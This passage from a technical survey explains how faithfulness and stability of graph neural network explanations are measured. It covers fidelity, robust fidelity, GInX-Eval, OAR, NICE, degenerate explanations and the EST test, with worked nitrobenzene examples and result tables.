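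This definition requires a cutoff. Rathee and colleagues avoid one by scaling the explainer's scores to sum to 1 and taking the entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which is lower when a few edges hold most of the weight. The nitrobenzene scores given earlier (0.9 for each N–O bond, 0.7 for C1–N, and so on) have an entropy of about 1.85. Equal scores for all nine bonds would give 2.20, and equal scores for the N–O bonds with zeros elsewhere would give 0.69.

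Studies equalise the size of explanations in several ways. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares explainers at sparsities of 0.6 and 0.7 and includes random edge scores as a baseline. Rathee and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the scores. A fixed share can still disadvantage an explainer that gives nonzero scores to only a few edges, because any further edges needed to reach that share are arbitrary.

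### The out-of-distribution problem

Fidelity is a valid measure only if the model's output is still meaningful when the input is part of a graph. The model is trained on whole graphs, so a fragment may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. When the probability drops, the cause may be lost evidence or just the unfamiliar input. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where the explanation is an NO₂ group with two edges, far smaller than any molecule the model was trained on.

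In intact nitrobenzene, the first layer of the GCN formula gives each oxygen a row of about 0.35 nitrogen and 0.5 oxygen. If the evaluator deletes the two N–O bonds but leaves the atoms in place, each oxygen has no neighbour except itself, and its row becomes 0 nitrogen and 1 oxygen. Ordinary molecules do not contain loose oxygen atoms, so nothing in training made the model handle such a row sensibly. The drop from 0.90 to 0.40 could come from the missing nitro group, from the two loose oxygens, or from both. The evaluator could check by deleting two ring bonds that the model does not use. If that also lowered the probability to 0.45, most of the Fid+ of 0.50 would probably be due to the damage from deleting bonds, not the loss of the nitro group.

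Deleting the loose oxygens as well leaves six carbons and a nitrogen. Without hydrogens, this is the same graph as aniline, whose amino group on a carbon ring is the other known cause of mutations. The model might well still predict "mutagenic", and Fid+ would then be close to zero even if the model had relied entirely on the nitro group.

Fid− has the same weakness. If the model averages its node representations, the nitrogen contributes a ninth of the average in the full molecule but a third when only the nitro group is left. Part of the 0.85 may come from this change. The error can also favour a wrong explanation. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a molecule whose amino group makes it mutagenic. The GNN still predicts "mutagenic" when given only a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment of the molecule,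 so the fragment looks like a faithful explanation.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, looked for the problem in practice. On MUTAG, the model's representations of toxic fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of the toxic molecules they came from. The researchers then scored the true explanations on a faithfulness scale based on Fid−, where 1 is best. On every dataset with known true explanations except Benzene, these scored only about 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, random edges scored highest. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the inverse of the true explanation, which marks everything except the right edges, scored highest.

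These results do not prove that strangeness is the cause. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the edges that people consider correct. But the rankings also depended on how they removed edges. Hard removal deletes the edges and any nodes left without edges, while soft removal keeps the whole structure and sets the edge weights to zero. With the same explanations, the top three explainers differed between the two methods on every dataset except Benzene.

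*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* takes a more favourable view of the two fidelity scores, because most explainers in the survey beat random edges on both. This is fairly weak evidence that the scores work. Randomly chosen edges are usually scattered and leave disconnected pieces that a GNN cannot pass messages between, so an explainer could beat them just by returning connected subgraphs.

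### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues keep the idea of removal but remove much less at a time. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random operation that keeps each edge of a graph with probability $\alpha$. Their scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(G_S))_y\big],$$
$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G_S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_S))_y\big].$$

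The first score deletes a random share of the explanation, $\alpha_1$ on average, and leaves everything else in place. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ recovers the original scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph is unchanged, so both scores are zero for any explanation. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, with 50 random samples.

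When the N–O bonds of nitrobenzene are the explanation, 81% of the samples for the first score delete nothing, 18% delete one N–O bond and 1% delete both. If deleting one bond lowers the probability by 0.20 and deleting both lowers it by 0.50, the score is $0.18 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0.50 \approx 0.04$. The values are therefore small and useful mainly for ranking explanations. On a molecule this small, only about ten of the 50 samples would delete a bond, and the rest would provide no information.

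To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues altered true explanations by removing 0% to 90% of their edges and adding 0% to 90% of the edges outside them. They measured each altered explanation's edit distance from the true one, which is the number of edges that differ. A good version of Fid+ should fall as this distance grows, giving a rank correlation of −1. The table shows the correlations for two architectures. Tree-Grid is like the Tree-Cycle dataset described earlier, but with grids in place of cycles.

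| Dataset | GCN, Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The improvement is large, and Fid− improves similarly. But the near-perfect correlations come from an easy test. Each is computed from six points, one for each share of true edges removed, and each point averages many explanations. The experiment shows that robust fidelity can rank groups of better and worse explanations by their average scores, but not that the score for a single molecule is reliable.

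On Tree-Grid with a GIN, every fidelity score ranked the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalises poorly on the task. If it did not learn to use the grids, edit distance from the grid is the wrong standard, and the scores may not be wrong. They also acknowledge that their fix still does not account for the size of an explanation, and that the whole graph, used as an explanation, still gets the best possible score.

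### Retraining on reduced graphs: GInX-Eval

An evaluator can train a model to handle altered graphs instead of making the graphs less unusual. One way is to train a second GNN on graphs with randomly dropped edges and use it to evaluate the fragments. *RAW-Explainer* describes this approach and its weakness on knowledge graphs, where explanations are concentrated around particular entities, so dropping edges uniformly may produce fragments unlike them.

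The procedure of Amara and colleagues, GInX-Eval, retrains the original model on the graphs that each explainer's choices produce:

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges by score.
2. Remove the top share $t$ of the explanatory edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat for larger values of $t$.

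The GInX score is the resulting error rate, $\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$. If the model performs badly even after it has had a chance to adapt, the missing edges presumably held information that it could not get elsewhere. A second score measures whether the most informative edges come first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big).$$

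If removing the first 10% of the edges lowers accuracy by 0.4, EdgeRank increases by 0.4. The same drop in accuracy between 80% and 90% removal adds only 0.08.

Amara and colleagues validated the method on BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset in which graphs contain either houses or grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the uninformative edges first, a fairly clear case of the out-of-distribution problem. With fine-tuning, removing the uninformative edges first did not reduce accuracy, while removing the true motif caused a sharp drop after the first 10%. Random removal began to lower accuracy after 20%.

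They then compared explainers at a cutoff close to the size of the true explanations, for example 10% of the edges on MUTAG and 30% on BA-2Motifs. Gradient-based methods and Occlusion had the lowest GInX scores on every dataset except Benzene, often no better than randomly chosen edges. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better. This reverses the ranking the researchers got from ordinary faithfulness scores.

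However, on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges damaged the model's predictions about as much as removing the true explanation. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations among edges. Breaking one bond can spoil a whole motif, so removing a few of the right edges at random has almost the same effect as removing all of them. If the method cannot distinguish the true explanation from random edges, a score no better than random is weak evidence against an explainer.

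Correlated edges can also cause a good explanation to score poorly. On MUTAG, the model still reached 85% accuracy with a random half of the edges removed, which means that many edges are redundant. Suppose a model relies on nitro groups and the explainer marks them correctly. Once they are removed, the model may learn during fine-tuning to use another feature that often accompanies them, and accuracy barely changes. GInX-Eval would then rate the explanation as uninformative, although it was faithful to the original model. The altered graphs may even reveal what was removed, since two disconnected oxygen atoms are a clear sign of a former nitro group. Amara and colleagues found that soft removal left such information available and reduced accuracy far less than hard removal, so they preferred hard removal.

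The procedure also requires new training for every explainer and every value of $t$, and it scores an explainer over a whole dataset instead of scoring individual explanations. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other metrics and supposed ground truths, not for routine use.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use retraining to test whether an explanation identifies real causes of the label, rather than whether it reflects what the model being explained relies on. They train a new GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explanation's score is the percentage gain in accuracy over an ordinary GNN. An explanation that identifies a real cause should improve accuracy,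 because the cause still predicts the label when other features of the graph change.

### Perturbing only what lies outside: OAR

Fang and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and disturb the rest of the graph. If the explanation contains most of what the model uses, changing the other edges should have little effect. They first define the quality of an explanation as the smallest number of edge changes outside it that would flip the predicted label. This number is hard to compute, and for a very good explanation no such change may exist. Their practical measure, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), replaces the search for a worst case with an average over random changes:

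1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and reconstructs them, on the original dataset.
2. Fix the explanation and randomly add and delete edges elsewhere, producing many altered graphs.
3. Run the GNN on each altered graph, and weight its output by how well the autoencoder reconstructs the graph. Poor reconstruction suggests an unusual graph, which gets a low weight.
4. Compare the weighted average with the original prediction. The closer they are, the better the explanation.

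Rathee and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to features. They replaced the features outside the explanation with values drawn from the dataset and reported how often the predicted label stayed the same.

Another option is to use a generative model to complete the fragment into a full graph. Fang and colleagues object that such a model introduces associations learned from its training data. In the Mutagenicity data, molecules with chlorine always have an amino group too, so the generator tends to add an amino group to a chlorine fragment. The GNN then classifies the completed molecule as mutagenic, which makes the chlorine appear responsible.

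Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers on four datasets by recall, the share of the true edges each one found, and checked whether other scores gave the same ranking. On Mutagenicity, OAR put all 15 pairs of explainers in the same order as recall, while a removal-based score matched recall on 73% of them. On TR3, OAR matched recall on 93% of the pairs and the removal-based score on 67%. On graphs made from handwritten digits, the removal-based score matched recall on only a third of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

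A simplified version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and limits the random changes to a small share of the edges. It agreed with recall on 80% of the pairs on Mutagenicity and 86% on TR3. Fang and colleagues recommend it over the full version because it is faster and does not require trusting a second opaque network. SimOAR closely resembles the robust Fid− of Zheng and colleagues. Both keep the explanation, change a small random part of the rest, and average the results. The main difference is that SimOAR can add edges as well as delete them.

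OAR can only reweight the altered graphs that its random changes produce. If all of them are strange, the score is still an average over strange graphs. In nitrobenzene, for example, with the nitro group fixed, any single deletion either opens the carbon ring or cuts the group off from it. OAR also has no counterpart to Fid+, since it never disturbs the explanation. An explanation that covers the whole graph leaves nothing to disturb and gets a perfect score, so explanations must still be compared at equal sizes.

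Fidelity was meant to test an explanation without needing a known answer, but Zheng and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both validate their scores by checking that they agree with known answers. That check is sound only if the models use the planted motifs.

### Noise in place of masks: NICE

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to masking itself. Multiplying a message by a mask weight $\rho_e$, as GNNExplainer does, weakens the information in it but also makes the message smaller. Let $\eta_e$ be the share of a layer's total squared message length that comes from edge $e$. After masking, the fraction of the total that remains is

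$$1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e.$$

If an edge supplies 20% of a layer's total and the mask cuts its message by 75%, the total shrinks by $0.75 \times 0.20 = 15\%$. After three such layers, the signal falls to about $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$ of its original strength. The later layers then receive weaker signals than they were trained on, even if the explainer has chosen the right edges. Luo, Yin and colleagues call this scale drift.

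Their alternative mixes the message $\mathbf{m}$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ of the same length but a random direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}} = \sqrt{\rho_e}\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

At $\rho_e = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho_e = 0$ it is pure noise. The noise is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, so the cross term in the squared length averages to zero. The average squared length is therefore $\rho_e\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 + (1-\rho_e)\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2$, the same as for the original message.

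NICE is an explainer built on this substitution. It learns which messages to restore to recover the prediction, with a penalty for restoring too many. It then scores each edge by how much restoring it helps, adding up gradients along the path from pure noise to the learned solution. Luo, Yin and colleagues tested NICE with GIN models on eight molecular tasks, four of them from B-XAIC. It beat the best competing explainer at finding the true edges by an average of 8.67% in recall and 7.57% in AUROC.

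This does not show that noise is a better way to evaluate explanations, but another of their experiments is relevant to that question. They kept either the true edges or an equal number of random ones, and either masked all the other messages or replaced them with noise. The table gives the resulting drop in the log-probability of the original prediction, counting any increase as zero.

| Task | Masking, true edges kept | Masking, random edges kept | Noise, true edges kept | Noise, random edges kept |
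|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rings | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Large ring | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Alkane-carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Noise disturbs the prediction much less than masking on the two ring tasks. This benefit mostly disappears on the other four tasks, and with random edges noise disturbs the prediction more than masking on all four. Luo, Yin and colleagues point out that noise still kept the model's internal representation of the graph at least as close to the original as masking did in all those cases. They conclude that preserving the length of messages controls only one source of disturbance, because a message in a random direction can still push a prediction across a decision boundary.

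The comparison between true and random edges matters more to an evaluator. A useful test should show a smaller drop when the true edges are kept. Masking and noise each show this on three of the six tasks. On Benzene, keeping random edges preserves the prediction better than keeping the benzene ring under both methods. Luo, Yin and colleagues also use ordinary fidelity to assess how faithful NICE's explanations are, although their analysis of masking calls that kind of score into question.

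## Why faithfulness scores disagree and what they miss

Fidelity, robust fidelity and OAR all alter part of a graph and measure how much the prediction changes. They alter different parts in different ways, and this difference alone can reverse a ranking of explanations.

The earlier example, nitrobenzene with a second nitro group, has twelve bonds, six in the ring and six in the nitro groups (two C–N and four N–O). Suppose a model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 if the ring is intact and at least one nitro group is complete, meaning it has both its N–O bonds. The probability is 0.80 if the ring is broken or missing, and 0.20 if neither nitro group is complete. One explanation marks the six ring bonds, and another marks the six nitro-group bonds. The table shows how far the probability falls under two tests of whether each explanation is sufficient, so a smaller fall is better.

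| Explanation | All other bonds deleted (Fid−) | One other bond deleted at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ring bonds | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Nitro-group bonds | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Fid− ranks the nitro groups first, and the model relies mainly on them. The single-deletion test ranks the ring first because deleting one bond cannot disrupt both nitro groups.

### The choices behind a score

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the existing scores fit one general form. Let $R$ be the explanation and $C$ the rest of the graph. Let $p_R$ be a rule for drawing altered graphs that keep $R$ intact, and $p_C$ a rule for drawing altered graphs that keep $C$ intact. With $d$ as a measure of the difference between two outputs of the model,

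$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big].$$

An explanation is sufficient (low Suf) if changing the rest of the graph hardly affects the model's output, and necessary (high Nec) if changing the explanation itself does affect it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better, and define overall faithfulness as their harmonic mean.

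Each score is then defined by its choice of $d$ and of the altered graphs. For Fid−, $p_R$ always returns the explanation alone, while for robust Fid− it returns the graph with a random share of the edges outside the explanation deleted. A score called unfaithfulness keeps every edge and sets the features outside the explanation to zero. The choice of $d$ matters too. If the probabilities of three classes move from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the predicted class keeps its probability, so a fidelity score shows no change, but the absolute changes over all three classes add up to 0.6.

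Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that two versions of Suf or Nec can differ by as much as $d$ allows. For Suf, the proof puts all the weight on an altered graph that contains the explanation but gets a very different prediction. Because this is an extreme case, the proof doesn't establish how large the disagreement usually is.

Their experiment on real scores used Motif2, an artificial dataset in which a motif attached to a larger base graph determines the label. They compared three models that extract a subgraph and predict from it. GSAT scores each edge by the probability of keeping it, while LECI and CIGA aim to find subgraphs that predict the label equally well in new settings. When the altered graphs included some with a different base, rescaled sufficiency was 81 for LECI, 78 for GSAT and 65 for CIGA. When the researchers only deleted edges, it was 84 for GSAT, 82 for LECI and 73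 for CIGA. GSAT and LECI swapped places, but their leads of two or three points are about as large as the variation between training runs. On two other datasets, changing how the graphs were altered in the same way left the order unchanged, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often rankings flip in practice.

Their case against the usual necessity scores is stronger. Suppose a model uses only the two N–O bonds of nitrobenzene. One explanation marks those two bonds, and another marks all nine bonds in the molecule. Under robust Fid+, each explanation loses at least one N–O bond in 19% of the samples, so both get the same score. Ordinary Fid+ also gives them the same score, because it deletes both N–O bonds in either case.

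The remedy is to delete a fixed number of marked edges. With one deletion, the two-bond explanation always loses an N–O bond, while the nine-bond explanation loses one only two times in nine. The smaller explanation would lose this advantage if the number of deletions grew with the size of the explanation, so Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tie the number to the average graph size in the dataset. They tested this on Motif2 by enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Their score fell from 54 to 34, while Robust Fid+ slightly rewarded the padding, rising from 18 to 21.

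### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They prove that for some GNNs the only strictly faithful explanation is useless.

The proof concerns injective GNNs, which give different outputs for different inputs. Researchers want expressive models to have this property, because a model that gives two graphs the same output cannot label them differently. But it also means that deleting any edge within the model's reach changes the output, even if only from 0.9000 to 0.8999. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore contain everything within reach. Whatever the model has learned, that is everything up to $L$ steps away for a node in a model with $L$ layers, and the whole graph for graph classification.

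The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are two classes.
- The tests may delete parts of the graph but not add any. If they can add parts, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist, because someone could always add the pattern that marks the other class.
- In node classification, messages travel only between neighbours.
- $d$ compares probabilities. If it compared only predicted labels, most small changes would not count and the proof would fail.

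Azzolin, Longa and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether a GNN can learn to be injective, and note that accepting less than perfect faithfulness allows smaller, more informative explanations. The theorem does not apply, for example, to an evaluator who ignores changes below 0.01. It is still a good reason to limit an explanation's size when optimizing its sufficiency score.

Self-explainable GNNs can be exceptions to the theorem. A small explanation can be strictly faithful if the extractor returns the same subgraph regardless of changes elsewhere in the graph, and the classifier receives no information from outside that subgraph.

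### Accurate models with unrelated explanations

Real self-explainable GNNs often fall well short of this. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared the explanations of four such models with random subgraphs of the same size. On BA-2Motifs, one model classified every graph correctly, but Fid+ was 0.01 for its explanations and 0.50 for random subgraphs. Across the 14 combinations of model and dataset in which the model was accurate enough to judge, random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations on Fid+ in seven and on Fid− in three. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

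The comparison also shows how misleading a score can be without a baseline. On a set of 188 molecules, the class probabilities of a model called ProtGNN barely changed whether only the explanation or only a random subgraph was kept. Without the random subgraph for comparison, the explanation's sufficiency would have looked excellent.

One cause is leakage, where information from outside the explanation still reaches the classifier. Many of these models give unimportant edges a low weight instead of removing them, so the classifier still receives some information from the whole graph. Others give the classifier representations of nodes that already contain information from outside the explanation. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tried to reduce this leakage. Weighting each node in the final readout by its importance improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons. Forcing the weights to be exactly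 0 or 1 helped a model called RAGE, but it cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%, probably because all-or-nothing choices are hard to train by gradient descent.

Closing every leak would still not be enough, because the extractor sees the whole graph and can convey information through its choice of subgraph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, illustrate this with graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no edges and no bearing on the label. Consider this model:

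- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "positive" for violet, "negative" for green, and 0.5 for anything else.

The model classifies every graph correctly, and its classifier uses only the explanation. But a user who sees a green node learns nothing about why the graph is negative, because the extractor has already determined the label and the colour only encodes it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

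They prove that for five published designs, including GSAT, a model of this kind achieves the lowest possible expected loss. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, and that every graph contains, for each class, a node that can serve as that class's code. In real data, background pixels and punctuation marks can serve as these nodes. The theorem shows that the training objective allows a degenerate solution, but not that training will find one. The code is also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet gives an equally good model. The same explanation can therefore accompany opposite labels in two models.

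Degenerate explanations can also be perfectly stable. In this example, the green node is the explanation as long as the label stays negative, so no attack that preserves the label can change the explanation.

A developer who controls training can plant unrelated explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy. These explanations can look plausible. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the models' explanations marked the digit almost perfectly, so they would have scored highly when compared with the known answer. But the models also depended on coloured patches in the corners. When the researchers swapped the patch colours for those of another class, accuracy fell from almost 100% to below 4%.

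### Why common tests pass them, and how EST finds them

Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the model returns the green node as its explanation and answers "negative". Fid− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, the extractor treats the tie as "not more blue" and the answer is still "negative", so the explanation looks sufficient. Fid+ removes the green node, and the classifier falls back to 0.5, so the explanation also looks necessary. Robust fidelity deletes edges, which does not change the number of red and blue nodes, so the green node passes that test too.

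The violet node does fail Fid−, because the model also predicts "negative" when given that node alone. So the same model can look faithful on one class and unfaithful on the other. Necessity scores don't help with either class, because removing a code always changes the output of a classifier that relies on it.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph between the explanation and the full graph and takes the largest change in output:

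$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

In the example, deleting two red nodes leaves one red node and two blue ones, which flips the prediction. Six of the 32 subsets of the five coloured nodes have a blue majority, so random sampling would soon find one. Larger graphs have too many subsets to try, so the researchers draw 50 at random. Each draw keeps the explanation, about half of the other nodes, and about half of the remaining edges outside the explanation. The researchers take the largest change instead of the average so that many harmless deletions don't hide a damaging one.

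They tested EST on planted explanations known to be unrelated to the models' decisions, and on others built to contain all the information needed for the label. A good test should reject the unrelated explanations and accept the sufficient ones. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each test rejected because some change altered the prediction or made it very uncertain. The "swap" test replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph.

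| Explanations | Fid− | Robust Fid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, red and blue nodes | 12 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Unrelated, digits | 65 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Unrelated, molecules | 21 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Unrelated, sentences | 51 | 14 | 7 | 62 |
| Sufficient, red and blue nodes | 1 | 0 | 78 | 1 |
| Sufficient, digits | 1 | 15 | 35 | 5 |

EST has the best overall record. The swap test rejects many sufficient explanations, so a rejection is weak evidence that an explanation is insufficient, despite the test's impressive-looking results on digits and molecules.

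EST still failed to reject half of the unrelated explanations on the red and blue graphs. A likely reason is that its samples rarely change which color is in the majority. If a graph has 60 red nodes and 20 blue, a typical sample keeps about 30 red and 10 blue, so red almost always remains the majority. Drawing more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

False alarms are also possible, because a random fragment may be out of distribution, and taking the worst of 50 makes a misleading change in the prediction more likely. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept that risk because they consider passing an unfaithful explanation worse. Sufficient explanations were rarely rejected for coloured nodes and digits, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon there. They did not run this check for molecules, where fragments are often chemically strange, so it's unclear how many of the 94%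 were rejected for the right reason.

Degenerate explanations also arose without any intent to deceive, in some models trained in the ordinary way with settings that favoured small explanations. On the digits, the SMGNN model was 86.8% accurate but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT was 94.7% accurate on the same data and highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. In one run on the coloured nodes, however, GSAT typically marked a single red node for "negative" and a single blue node for "positive". Those colours are relevant, but one node cannot show which colour is in the majority. Fid− rejected 0.9% of these explanations, while EST rejected 58.7%.

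EST tests only sufficiency, and padding an explanation can only help it pass. On the sentence data, an ordinary GSAT model marked every word, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

### Stating what the explanation claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many disagreements between faithfulness scores arise because the scores are based on different interpretations of an explanation, rather than because the scores are wrong. A faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but a set of highlighted features could mean that the prediction depended on these features, or that these features were enough to produce it. Until one meaning is chosen, the requirement to be faithful is incomplete.

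They support this by expressing each of eight criteria, mostly developed for text and tabular data, as three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. All eight use the model's output on those inputs as the standard, but they test different claims. In the two-nitro example, the nitro groups nearly suffice by themselves, and no single deletion outside the ring matters. Both are true, so the two tests do not contradict each other.

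Shanklin and colleagues then ask what could justify choosing one claim over another, and answer with an example from consumer credit. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits joint effects evenly, so it assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, and a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. An even split is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a score, but it is less useful to an applicant looking for an error in their record that raised the score substantially.

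The same problem arises with graphs whenever two bonds matter only together. It also limits how much the theorem about injective GNNs matters, since strict faithfulness is only one, very demanding, way to complete the requirement, and evaluators rarely need it.

This argument does not justify every disagreement. If an explanation is meant to show that each marked edge matters, a score that doesn't change when unimportant edges are added is a bad test of it. Shanklin and colleagues also distinguish differences between claims from errors in measuring a single claim, which the out-of-distribution problem can cause. Their framework covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it would not cover retraining methods such as GInX-Eval.

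A degenerate explanation can be accurate about the classifier but wrong about the whole model. Here the classifier used only the green node, but that node is not why the graph is negative, because the extractor decided by counting other nodes. An evaluator has to say which of the two a claim is about, since users will almost always assume it is about the whole model.

### Choosing a metric for the claim

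The table matches common claims with tests and their main weaknesses.

| Claim | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction depended on this part | Delete it (Fid+) | Ignores padding, and scores low if the graph has other evidence for the label |
| Each marked edge matters | Delete a fixed number of marked edges | Cannot expose a degenerate explanation |
| This part is enough by itself | Keep only this part (Fid−) | The fragment may be unlike the training data |
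| No deletion elsewhere would change the label | Delete many combinations of outside nodes and edges (EST) | Passes padded explanations and can raise false alarms |
| The scores predict the effect of a change | Compare predicted with actual changes (infidelity) | Depends on which changes the evaluator tries |

Infidelity, one of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote, makes sense for explainers whose scores predict how far the model's probability will fall when edges are deleted, but not for those that only rank edges. It averages the squared errors of these predictions. Suppose an explainer gives each of nitrobenzene's two N–O bonds a score of 0.25. If deleting both bonds lowers the probability by 0.50, the error is zero. If deleting one lowers it by only 0.20, the error is 0.05.

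The evaluator must also decide how strict the test should be. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues recommend stricter tests where the stakes are high or someone may tamper with the input. The strictest tests allow any change outside the explanation, including added nodes and edges, and count any shift in the class probabilities. Looser tests only delete parts of the graph and count only changes in the predicted label, which may be enough when inputs vary little. The evaluator should publish the test with the score, because a provider who can keep the test private can pick the one that gives its explanations the best score.

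Two users of the same model may therefore need different tests. A chemist who wants to make the two-nitro molecule harmless needs to know which groups to remove, so the explanation should pass a deletion test, preferably one that replaces the groups with something chemically realistic. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses a protected attribute needs evidence that nothing outside the explanation matters. EST with many samples is a reasonable start, but its deletions are random. An auditor who knows which attribute to suspect has a much better test, which is to change that attribute directly, as the researchers did with the coloured patches.

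## Measuring stability and proving limits on it

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because the explainer makes random choices, because someone has retrained the model, or because the graph has changed slightly. If the model and the graph are the same, any difference comes from the explainer. But a retrained model may rely on different evidence, and then its explanations should change. An evaluator therefore has to vary only one of these three things at a time.

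### Running the explainer again

GNNExplainer starts from random edge weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs can produce different masks. Plain gradients involve no random choices, so they give the same result every time.

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran five explainers with three random seeds each, kept the top ten edges from each run, and calculated the Jaccard index between the edge sets for each pair of an explainer's runs. The table shows the average of the three comparisons for three of the explainers. RCExplainer looks for a set of edges whose removal strongly affects the prediction. The "random edges" column is a rough calculation, not taken from the benchmark, of how much two random sets of ten edges would overlap in a graph of average size.

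| Dataset | Average edges | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

GNNExplainer was the least consistent of the five on every dataset except MUTAG. It scored 0.80 on AIDS, but random edges would score about 0.45, and any molecule with ten edges or fewer automatically scores 1. Its scores across the six datasets follow the same order as the random overlaps, so much of the difference between datasets probably comes from graph size.

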